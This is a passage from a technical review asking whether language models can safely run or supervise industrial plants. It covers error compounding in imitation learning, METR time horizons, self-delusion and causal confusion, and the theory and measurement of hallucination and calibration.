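If the imitator adds $a\,x$ to its action, each step multiplies an error in $x$ by $1.125+a$ in the first plant and by $-0.969+a$ in the second. These factors differ by about 2.09, so for any value of $a$, at least one has an absolute value of 1.047 or more. An error in at least one plant therefore grows at least fourfold in 32 steps and almost a hundredfold in 100.

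Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a four-dimensional version of the first plant, with 8,192 expert runs for training and test runs of up to 32 steps. As they trained an ordinary imitator for longer, its error on held-out recordings fell while its error when controlling the plant rose. An engineer who tested the imitators only on recordings would therefore have picked the wrong one. Random actions, or no action at all, caused larger errors at first but smaller errors than every learned controller in the end, because the plant kept damping their effects.

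Carrying out actions in chunks helped most. The controller took four or eight actions at a time without reacting to new measurements, so it could not amplify its own errors during a chunk, and the plant had time to settle. This prevented errors from growing exponentially in the simulation, but it relies on a plant that is stable by itself.

Diffusion policies, which turn random noise into actions, also did better than the ordinary imitator. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that randomness can help when the recordings do not show which correction is right. In a simpler, one-dimensional example, suppose each step multiplies an error by either 1.1 or −1.1, and the recordings do not show which. The controller picks one of the two possible corrections at random, with equal odds. The right one removes the error, and the wrong one makes it 2.2 times as large.

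After ten steps, an error has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of remaining, but if it does, it is about 2,700 times its original size, so the average error still grows. Randomness can thus replace steady growth with rare, very large errors, which may be worse in a safety-critical plant. The example shows how randomness could help, but not that trained diffusion policies work this way.

Recordings can solve the problem if they include small displacements in every direction and the expert's corrections, because the imitator can then learn which way to correct $x$. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, with such recordings, the loss of ordinary behaviour cloning grows at most in proportion to $H$, even on a plant that is unstable without control, provided that the expert stabilises it. A demonstrator can produce these recordings by adding random noise to the commands. Robot models such as π0.7 already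 combine recordings of corrected mistakes with action chunks and a method related to diffusion.

Without well-spread data, no method that learns only from recordings is safe on every unstable plant. In the worst case, the error grows like $2^H$ over $H$ steps, or about a millionfold in 20 steps. Predicting actions in chunks, adding randomness or using memory of past steps cannot prevent this.

All the exponential results assume that the imitator does not know how the plant works. An engineer who has an accurate equation for the plant can limit the choice to controllers that keep it stable. This favors the conventional controller beneath a slow language model, since the controller's designer normally has such an equation. Even without one, errors do not always grow exponentially. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' tests also had continuous actions, and its imitators did no worse in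 longer runs.

### When training misses the decisive step

Most of these results concern models that make only small errors on the expert's recordings. But on Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-shaped graphs, next-token training leaves a large error at the most important step, choosing the branch that leads to the goal. The model learns only to follow a branch from node to node.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs until the models reproduced every training path. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did no better than random guessing, which is right about 50% of the time with two branches and 20% with five. A GPT-2 model pretrained on ordinary text failed in the same way. Models started on a random branch almost always followed it to the end, whether or not it led to the goal.

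An average error rate hides this failure. Suppose a graph has five paths, each with five nodes after the centre. A model chooses the first node at random but gets the other four right when given the correct path so far. Its average accuracy is 84% per node, so LeCun's formula predicts that it gets $0.84^5$, or 42%, of whole paths right. It actually gets 20% right, and would still get 20% right if the paths had fifty nodes.

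More data would not necessarily help. To find the first node, the model has to trace the path back from the goal, and a mistake in any look-up gives a wrong answer. If there were ten possible operations for each of five look-ups, only one of 100,000 combinations would work, and the model would get no signal about how close the others were. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the later nodes cannot help it find the right combination.

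Two changes to the training confirm this explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the models write the path backwards from the goal, every step became a simple look-up, and even small models trained from scratch could learn the task. They also tried replacing the correct nodes in the models' input with a placeholder, so that the models had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. With this multi-token training, the models usually failed to learn even the training graphs. On some easier graphs they succeeded, and learned the nodes nearest the goal first.

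*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) likewise notes that the multi-token remedy worked inconsistently, but counts the results as further evidence that training on correct prefixes causes the failure. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) proposes an objective that does not depend on token order, which encourages a model to use both earlier and later tokens in a sequence. According to *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), a badly learned first step can also set off a cascade of errors when the model runs, so this failure can add to the errors that grow with length.

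Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that checking and backtracking cannot recover a plan that the model never learned. In this task, though, a simple program could try one branch after another until it reached the goal. In a plant, trying branches this way works only if the operator can undo a wrong first step. A controller can discard a bad plan before acting on it, but it can't reverse a step such as mixing two chemicals.

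Models can also avoid the failure by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, if their training includes such steps. In the star graph, they could write the path backwards first and then reverse it. Most leading models now write out their reasoning in some form.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that, without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough, ranging from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved most of the test. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that require several sequential steps of reasoning, including chains of look-ups like those in the star graph. The failure is therefore not a fixed limit on models that start from next-token prediction, but Astra has also had post-training, and the test does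 not show what caused the improvement.

### How long current models keep going

The most widely cited measurements of long runs come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, mainly on software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert takes, not the time the model runs.

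If a model fails at a constant rate, its chance of success halves with each additional horizon $h$ of work. The longest task $t_p$ that it completes with probability $p$ is then

$$t_p=h\,\log_2\frac1p$$

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, at 16 hours or more. At 16 hours, a constant failure rate would give an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* reports a measured 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, though the site is a weak source.

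Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the task's length. This method does not assume a constant failure rate. The last column below shows the logistic curve that gives a 50% success rate at 16 hours and 80% at 3 hours 6 minutes.

| Required success | Task length at a constant failure rate | Task length on a logistic curve |
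|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 16 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations that no measurement supports. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. The table supports his point, since two reasonable curves that agree at 50% differ by a factor of five at 99.9%.

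An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, departed even further from a constant failure rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports its 50% horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes. At a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

The likely reason is that tasks differ in more than length. A model fails some short tasks because they need a skill it lacks, while some long tasks consist of work it does well. As tasks get longer, the success rate therefore falls faster at first than the constant-rate formula predicts, and then more slowly. On the logistic curve for Mythos Preview, the success rate at 32 hours is 36%, compared with 25% at a constant failure rate. Self-correction could also slow the decline, but we can't tell the two explanations apart from the curve.

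The figures are very uncertain at the top of the range because METR has few tasks that long. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its expanded set take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Lee reports that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could hardly tell where its limit was.

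Even so, the results count against the simplest form of LeCun's argument. Suppose a 16-hour task takes a model 100,000 tokens. By his formula, a 50% success rate would require no more than one error in about 144,000 tokens. Either the models make errors that rarely, or most of their errors do not matter or get corrected.

Mistakes in software are unusually easy to correct, because a model can run its program, read the error message and try again. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and verification, rather than to larger models. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that "very few of our tasks are punishing" of single errors. A long time horizon on these tasks does not show that a model could run a plant for as long, since some mistakes in a plant cause damage before anyone can correct them.

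There is little evidence that language models correct their own errors in control systems. When the language model in Rosenthal's distillation column eventually produced a change to reverse its own drift, the safety gate rejected it as too abrupt. A late correction may need to be larger than the safety limits allow.

Newer data from real work are less encouraging than METR's trend. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI published about its own research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks tend to leave out because a program must be able to score every task. His comparison includes little from Anthropic, which had not released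 similarly detailed figures.

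## Does the model mistake its own actions for evidence?

Ordinary errors accumulate because a model copies an expert imperfectly, but even a model that predicts the expert perfectly can fail in another way. An expert's action is evidence about what the expert knows. When the model acts in the expert's place, its action provides no such evidence, but a next-token predictor uses it as if it did. The DeepMind report *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion.

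### A prize in one of two boxes

A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a frog is in the other. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model trains on recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

The model predicts the expert as well as anyone could from these recordings. Before the expert chooses, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has chosen, it predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

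Now the model has to choose. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, so it picks one at random, say box 1. The program adds this choice to the model's input, just as it would add the expert's. The model again predicts a prize with certainty, although the right probability is 1/2.

Write $\theta$ for the hidden fact (where the prize is), $a$ for the action and $o$ for what follows. There are two ways to update the probability of $\theta$:

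$$\text{conditioning: }P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$\text{intervening: }P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

Conditioning treats the action as an observation. Intervening, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, treats it as something imposed by a chooser who did not know $\theta$. The term that drops out is $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that the expert would take this action if $\theta$ were true. Before the box is open there is no $o$, so the last term is absent from both formulas, and the probability that the prize is in box 1 is

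$$\frac{\tfrac12\times1}{\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times0}=1\quad\text{(conditioning)},\qquad \tfrac12\quad\text{(intervening)}$$

The intervention formula keeps $P(o\mid\theta,a)$, so the model can still learn from the results of its actions.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated repeated choices among five levers. The best lever gives a reward 75% of the time, and each of the others does 25% of the time. The expert, who knows which lever is best, pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator starts with a 20% probability that any given lever is the best. The formulas give the following probabilities that the lever it has just pulled is the best.

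| How the imitator treats its own pull | After a payout | After no payout |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence (conditioning) | 82% | 33% |
| As an intervention | 43% | 8% |

With conditioning, even an unrewarded pull makes the lever look better, because the pull looks like the expert's choice and this outweighs the bad result. The conditioning imitator settled on a wrong lever in two of three 20-round runs. In one of these two runs, it pulled the same wrong lever 19 times, although only five of the 20 pulls produced a reward. With the intervention formula, the imitator mostly pulled the best lever by the end of all three runs.

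### A relief valve

The same mistake could occur in a plant, as an invented example shows. Suppose operators open a relief valve whenever they know the pressure is high, and never otherwise, and that the pressure is high 10% of the time. A model learns from logs that record the valve but not the pressure. It correctly predicts that operators open the valve on 10% of occasions. If it controls the valve by sampling from this prediction, it opens the valve on a random tenth of occasions, and then

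$$P(\text{high}\mid\text{open})=\frac{0.1\times1}{0.1\times1+0.9\times0}=1,\qquad P(\text{high}\mid\mathrm{do}(\text{open}))=0.1$$

The model now treats high pressure as certain, though the correct probability is still 10%. It may then issue the commands that follow high pressure in the logs, such as cutting the feed. If it leaves the valve shut, it makes the opposite mistake and treats normal pressure as certain. Out of 100 occasions with high pressure, it would leave the valve shut in about 90 and continue as if the pressure were normal.

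More logs or a larger model would not help, because the model already predicts the operators' actions as well as the logs allow. Conventional estimators avoid the mistake by design. A Kalman filter, for example, treats the controller's command as a known input to the plant's equation, never as evidence about the plant's earlier state.

The problem disappears if the model's input reveals what the operators knew. If the input includes a reliable pressure reading, the action adds no information about the pressure, and both formulas give the same answer. With an imperfect gauge, the mistake is rarer but still happens. If a reading leaves a 1% chance of high pressure, the model opens the valve in 1% of such cases and then treats high pressure as certain.

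Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many domains, because observations are informative enough, but to matter when observations are ambiguous and the model cannot gather more. Text is often ambiguous in this way, since writers rely on knowledge and intentions they do not write down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training data, people who named an author usually knew the name, so the model may continue as if the guess were correct. This is one way a model could come to make confident false statements.

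### Training that repairs it

Ortega and colleagues' remedy uses different training signals for observations and actions. For observations, the model gets the usual log loss. For actions, it predicts what the expert would do, then samples its own action. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what they would have done, and the loss depends on that answer. But the model's own action is the one that takes effect and enters the history.

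Suppose an operator corrects the valve model in this way. After the model opens the valve at random, the pressure is high in 10% of cases, so the operator recommends the high-pressure response 10% of the time. The model correctly learns to predict that response with 10% probability.

DAgger uses nearly the same procedure, but to reduce errors in unfamiliar situations, so it helps less as the imitator gets better at predicting the expert. When the expert has information the imitator lacks, the correction remains necessary however well the imitator predicts.

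Recordings alone cannot replace the expert. If the model opens the valve at a point where the recorded operator left it shut, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Switching to a recording in which the operator did open the valve would not help, because the pressure was high in that recording. Ortega and colleagues called training from recordings alone an open problem, and warned that adding a model's own text to its training corpus would only confirm its delusions.

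Douglas and colleagues nevertheless found that retraining a model on its own runs can work without an expert if the data include the real outcomes. They tested this with a padlock that had 15 switches. The correct positions of ten switches were fixed, and the other five changed from game to game. The recorded players knew the whole code, so their last moves always opened the lock. A small transformer trained on these games could learn the ten fixed positions but had to guess the rest, and it predicted that its guesses would succeed.

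The researchers then trained the model on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures. Its predictions of success became more accurate, and the KL divergence between them and the true rate fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of games in which it found the code barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining could not give it the code.

A model can also wrongly treat its own action as evidence about who is acting. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. An opening heart wins half the time, while an opening diamond always wins if two more diamonds follow and otherwise loses. In recordings of random players, an opening diamond wins only a quarter of the time, because the player usually chooses a heart later. Two-thirds of the winning games therefore start with a heart. A model prompted to win also opens with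 a heart two-thirds of the time, even though it would win every time if it opened with a diamond, because it would then choose the other two diamonds.

Each round of retraining on the model's own winning games doubles the odds of an opening diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then to 2:1 and 4:1. In noughts and crosses, two rounds of retraining raised the average score from 0.71 to 0.83 for a model that moved first against a random opponent. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

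Training by reward works for a similar reason, because the reward depends on what the model's own actions cause. Douglas and colleagues suggest that training chatbots by reward may already reduce self-delusion. Evidence on repeated choices is mixed. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Gemma 2 models histories of earlier choices and measured how often they repeated the most frequent one regardless of its payoff. For histories with up to ten repetitions, reward training cut this rate from 70% to 35% in the smallest model, but the rate stayed high for more repetitive histories.

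In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), reward-trained models earned more on average than the original model but permanently abandoned the best option more often. Training with rewards can therefore correct a bias towards past actions and still lead a model to settle on an option too early.

All these repairs require the model to act during training. A simulator can replace the real plant only if it includes the facts that operators know but the model does not.

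### Causal confusion

A learner can also fail when its input contains everything the expert used. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can predict braking accurately from the light, so it may learn to brake only when the light is already on. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian. The same network trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on the pedestrian and drives well.

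Self-delusion arises because the learner lacks information. In causal confusion, the learner has the information but relies on a correlate of the expert's action instead of its cause. Another model could fit the recordings equally well and drive safely, so choosing the right inputs can solve the problem.

Extra information can therefore make an imitator worse. De Haan and colleagues cite a realistic driving simulation in which Wang and colleagues compared models with and without a record of the car's recent path.

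| Input | Prediction error on recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without recent path | 0.99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The model given the recent path as an extra input predicted the recorded driving better but drove worse, although the number of collisions varied widely between runs. The recent path shows what the driver was just doing, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing, so a model can predict the next action well by relying on the previous one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this reliance the copycat problem.

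To find the real causes of an expert's actions, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs. They then ask the expert what to do in the situations where the subsets lead to the most different actions, such as when a pedestrian is in the road and the brake light is off. This method needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger. Rewards from trial runs can replace the expert's answers.

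### Tests on recent models

Few studies directly test large language models for self-delusion. Douglas and colleagues used small models on artificial games and left full-scale language models for later work. Most experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure related behaviour that could have causes other than self-delusion.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this directly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again with its first answer either visible or hidden. In some trials the second prompt contained no advice, so the model had learned nothing new about the city. In those trials, its confidence was still about right when the answer was hidden but 0.21 too high when it was visible, and it never changed a visible answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended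 to keep visible answers.

The bias did not appear when the prompt attributed the answer to another model, although a predictor that treated answers as evidence should have used that one too. A habit of consistency acquired in post-training may therefore explain the result better than self-delusion, which it resembles. When the task was much easier, picking the even number out of two, the model changed a planted wrong answer in 74.5% of cases. This agrees with Ortega and colleagues' prediction that the effect weakens when the correct answer is clear from the question.

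A sentence in a model's own reasoning can also strongly affect which action it prefers. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about a grid task and inserted an unsupported claim that its second choice was the correct move. The model switched its preference to that move in every case where it had given the action it would eventually have taken a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. The researchers wrote the claim themselves, so the test does not show how often a model misleads itself this way.

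Language models also settle early on one option, much like the conditioning imitator with its levers. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to learn which of two partners was better. They usually committed to one within a few rounds, and often chose the worse partner. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found similar persistence in GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek, even when both options were equally rewarding.

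Greedy action selection could produce the same pattern, since an agent that always takes the best option it has found so far may never discover a better one. Schmied and colleagues distinguished the two explanations by repeating an action in the history regardless of its payoff. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it still explored too little because it was greedy. Early commitment in larger models is therefore weak evidence of self-delusion.

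A model must distinguish its own actions from other input before it can treat them as interventions. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that post-trained models do this to some extent. The post-trained Llama 3.1 70B made more confident predictions when continuing its own text than another model's, while its base model showed almost no difference. In OLMo 3, the effect first appeared after supervised fine-tuning and grew with reward training. This greater confidence doesn't show that the models discount their own text as evidence, and it could even make self-delusion worse. G. and Lindsey did not test agents whose output alternates with tool results, as it would in a control loop.

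Models can also fail to make this distinction. Claude models usually describe words that researchers put into their answers as unintended. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models described such words as intentional when researchers had also inserted the matching concept into their earlier internal activity.

Robot researchers have concentrated on causal confusion. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to find a cup by looking for the bowl that always stood beside it in training. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to steer the learner towards the relevant parts of an image. *CofactVLA* (2026) addresses robot models that follow a prominent object or familiar layout instead of the instruction. Physical Intelligence's earlier models, for example, ignored instructions and kept putting rubbish in the bin. *CofactVLA* compares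 the model's processing with and without the instruction and suppresses what depends on the image alone. In the developers' tests on real robots in unfamiliar conditions, this raised the success rate by 52.3 percentage points. If independent tests confirm a gain of that size, causal confusion accounts for a large share of these models' failures outside their training conditions.

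## Can the model's errors be foreseen?

Engineers build safe systems from parts that fail. A temperature sensor that sometimes breaks is usable if it signals the fault, because the controller can switch to a spare. One that is never wrong by more than two degrees is also usable, because engineers can keep the plant two degrees further from its limit. Engineers could manage a language model's errors in the same way if the errors came with a warning or stayed within a known bound, as Du and Chan's stability result assumes.

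### Why base models make some errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a well-trained base model will make certain errors even if every statement in its training data is true. The argument applies to any model fitted to the distribution of text, not only models that predict one token at a time.

The analysis starts by comparing two tasks, producing valid statements and recognising them. Both involve a set of plausible statements, some valid (the set $V$) and the rest errors (the set $E$). In the recognition task, half of the test statements come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task with the help of a simple program that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors.

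This classifier can go wrong in two ways, and both imply errors in the text that the model generates. If it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$ and will sometimes produce it. Now suppose that it rejects valid statements that make up 5% of the training text. A calibrated model then also places about 5% of its probability on statements below the threshold. Valid statements can account for little of this, because they are few compared with the errors, so most of the 5% falls on errors. Adding the two effects gives

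$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that a generated statement is an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test statements that the classifier mislabels ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the shares of generated and training statements above the threshold. If the classifier mislabels 10% of statements, there are 100 possible errors for every valid statement, and $\delta$ is 0.02, then at least $0.20-0.01-0.02=17\%$ of generated statements are errors.

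The bound would be weak if $\delta$ were large, but the log loss tends to make it small. Suppose the model gives 90% of its probability to statements above the threshold, but they make up only 80% of the training text. Scaling their probabilities down would lower the average loss by up to 0.04 nats. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss under this rescaling has size $\delta$, so training can still lower the loss until $\delta$ is zero.

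Errors are hardest to avoid on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose 20% of the training examples about birthdays concern a person whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of examples seen once is roughly the chance that the next example is entirely new, so about 20% of the birthdays people later write about are missing from the training data. A calibrated base model states a date for these about as often as writers do, but it has to guess among 365 dates and is nearly always wrong. It should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the exact theorem gives a minimum of 18%.

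Plants have many facts of this kind. For example, the date of a pump's last overhaul may appear in only one work order, and it can't be inferred from anything else about the pump.

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. For example, a program that looks up answers in a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. By their theorem, a language model that makes no errors must be miscalibrated, but only in the sense that it no longer reproduces the frequencies in its training text. It says "I don't know" in places where writers gave an answer. Its confidence in the answers it does give can still be accurate.

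### When to decline

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer, but the tests that developers try to do well on mostly reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score than declining.

They propose that each question state a confidence target $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so a model with a probability $p$ of being right should answer only if

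$$p-9(1-p)>0\quad\Rightarrow\quad p>0.9$$

An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of −1, and one with a 95% chance has an expected score of 0.5.

In a plant, declining means handing control to a fallback, such as a conventional controller. If a right command from the model gains $G$ compared with the fallback and a wrong one loses $L$, the model should act only if the probability $p$ that its command is right exceeds $L/(L+G)$. If a right command saves €10 and a wrong one costs €90, the threshold is 90%. If a wrong one costs €9,990, it is 99.9%. When the possible loss is a destroyed plant and the gain is a little energy, the threshold is close to 100%. As in the Simplex architecture, the handover also has to happen while the fallback can still keep the plant safe.

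### Calibration before and after post-training

This rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. The best-known evidence that post-training can make it less accurate is a chart of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions, which OpenAI published in 2023 and Kalai and colleagues reprint. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but afterwards they did not.

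In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to free-text answers. For each question, they drew 50 answers from a model, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. In more than 650 experiments on four model families, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even the smallest ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

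Their explanation again depends on the log loss. If answers to which a base model assigned 70% probability were right only 60% of the time, moving some probability away from them would lower the loss, and training should find this simple correction. This explanation applies only if the model can tell how likely each answer is before it starts writing. When a model reasons in writing, it often reaches its answer only at the end, and base models that reasoned this way on mathematics problems were poorly calibrated. The type of post-training also affects calibration. In one family, a model with only supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the log loss, was better calibrated than one that developers had also trained on preferences.

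Training by reward on problems with checkable answers can further worsen a model's calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that before this stage, every model it tested had a calibration error above 0.3 on mathematics, so confidence and accuracy differed by more than 30 percentage points on average. Reward training then made the models more overconfident.

Users of commercial models usually cannot see the token probabilities, so they have to prompt the model for its confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and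 stating 25% each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, at 0.105. Five models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Post-training therefore does not always ruin calibration, but a buyer cannot assume that a newer model is well calibrated.

Good calibration on one test may not carry over to another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents and found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. If it were equally overconfident when controlling a plant under the 90% rule, it would almost always act, with an expected score of $0.82-9\times0.18=-0.80$ per decision, compared with 0 for handing over every time. Claude Fable 5 was much closer to calibrated on the same test.

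The gap between a model's stated chance of success and its actual success rate can be far larger on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model then tried to settle them, and the researchers had its successful proofs checked by computer. On the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open, the model gave itself an average 62% chance of success and settled 10%.

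| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The model's stated chances are badly wrong, but their order is informative. About 71% of the time, a conjecture that the model settled had a higher stated chance than one it did not settle. To use this ranking, an engineer could measure how often the model is right at each level of stated confidence and apply the 90% rule to the measured rates. By that standard, the model should have declined every conjecture in the table. The correction is less useful for GPT-5.6 Sol on the question-answering test, because nearly all its answers had a stated confidence above 90%, which left little difference in confidence to rank them by.

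A model's stated confidence can also be least reliable when it is high. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that acting on high confidence would be unsafe for most of the models it tested. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with an error of less than one percentage point at its highest confidence level. Claude Opus 4.5 was off by 5 points and Gemini 3.1 by 12.

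Developers can train for calibration directly. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports that existing methods help but leave models overconfident on questions unlike those in training, and it proposes a method intended to reduce this overconfidence. Most developers don't publish the calibration measurements that a plant engineer would need. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and finds no calibration results in any of them.

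### Drift over long outputs

Most calibration tests use short answers, but a model that supervises a plant may add to the same text for hours. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies how calibration changes as an output grows. At each step, the entropy of the model's distribution measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A calibrated model's average entropy on its own text should equal its average log loss on human text.

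In tests of base models with up to 72 billion parameters, on outputs of up to 1,024 tokens, log loss stayed level or fell slightly over the course of a human-written passage. When the models continued from their own text, their entropy kept rising. The quality of a model's writing tends to fall as its entropy rises.

Cao and colleagues suggest a cause that resembles the problem with birthdays. However large the corpus, some tokens or ideas appear in it only once. When the model produces one of these, it has little to guide what comes next, and the text goes wrong. Adding data helps slowly because it also adds new rarities. At a typical rate for ordinary prose, reducing the miscalibration to a tenth would take about 10 billion times as much data. For code, which has fewer rarities, it would take about a thousand times as much. Plant logs are repetitive and may behave more like code, but Cao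 and colleagues did not test any.

Chatbots write long, coherent answers despite this because their developers suppress the drift. A common method is to exclude improbable tokens when sampling the next one. Instruction tuning also lowers the entropy of the output, and in the largest models it lowers it too far, to below their log loss on human text. Both methods make the output more stable, but they also weaken a possible warning, because a monitor that calls the fallback when entropy rises would miss errors the model makes while entropy stays low.

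### How often current models give false answers

A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test and how it is scored. One widely used test, AA-Omniscience, asks factual questions that the model must answer from memory. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining, then reports the result on a scale from −100 to 100. It defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

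When Artificial Analysis released the *AA-Omniscience* test in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A later edition of *AA-Omniscience* ranks GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, 67%. Its score and accuracy imply that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined only 9%, which is a hallucination rate of about 73%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A model that knows very little can reach such a rate by declining nearly every question it cannot answer.

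Newer models may be better at declining to answer. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon leads version 1.1 of the test with a score of 54. Scores on this version are not comparable with those on the original. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives the model's hallucination rate, though the site is a weak source. If the definition of the rate has not changed, these figures mean that the model answered about 56% of the questions correctly and 2% wrongly, and declined 42%. A supervisor with that profile would often hand over to the fallback but would seldom send the plant a wrong answer.

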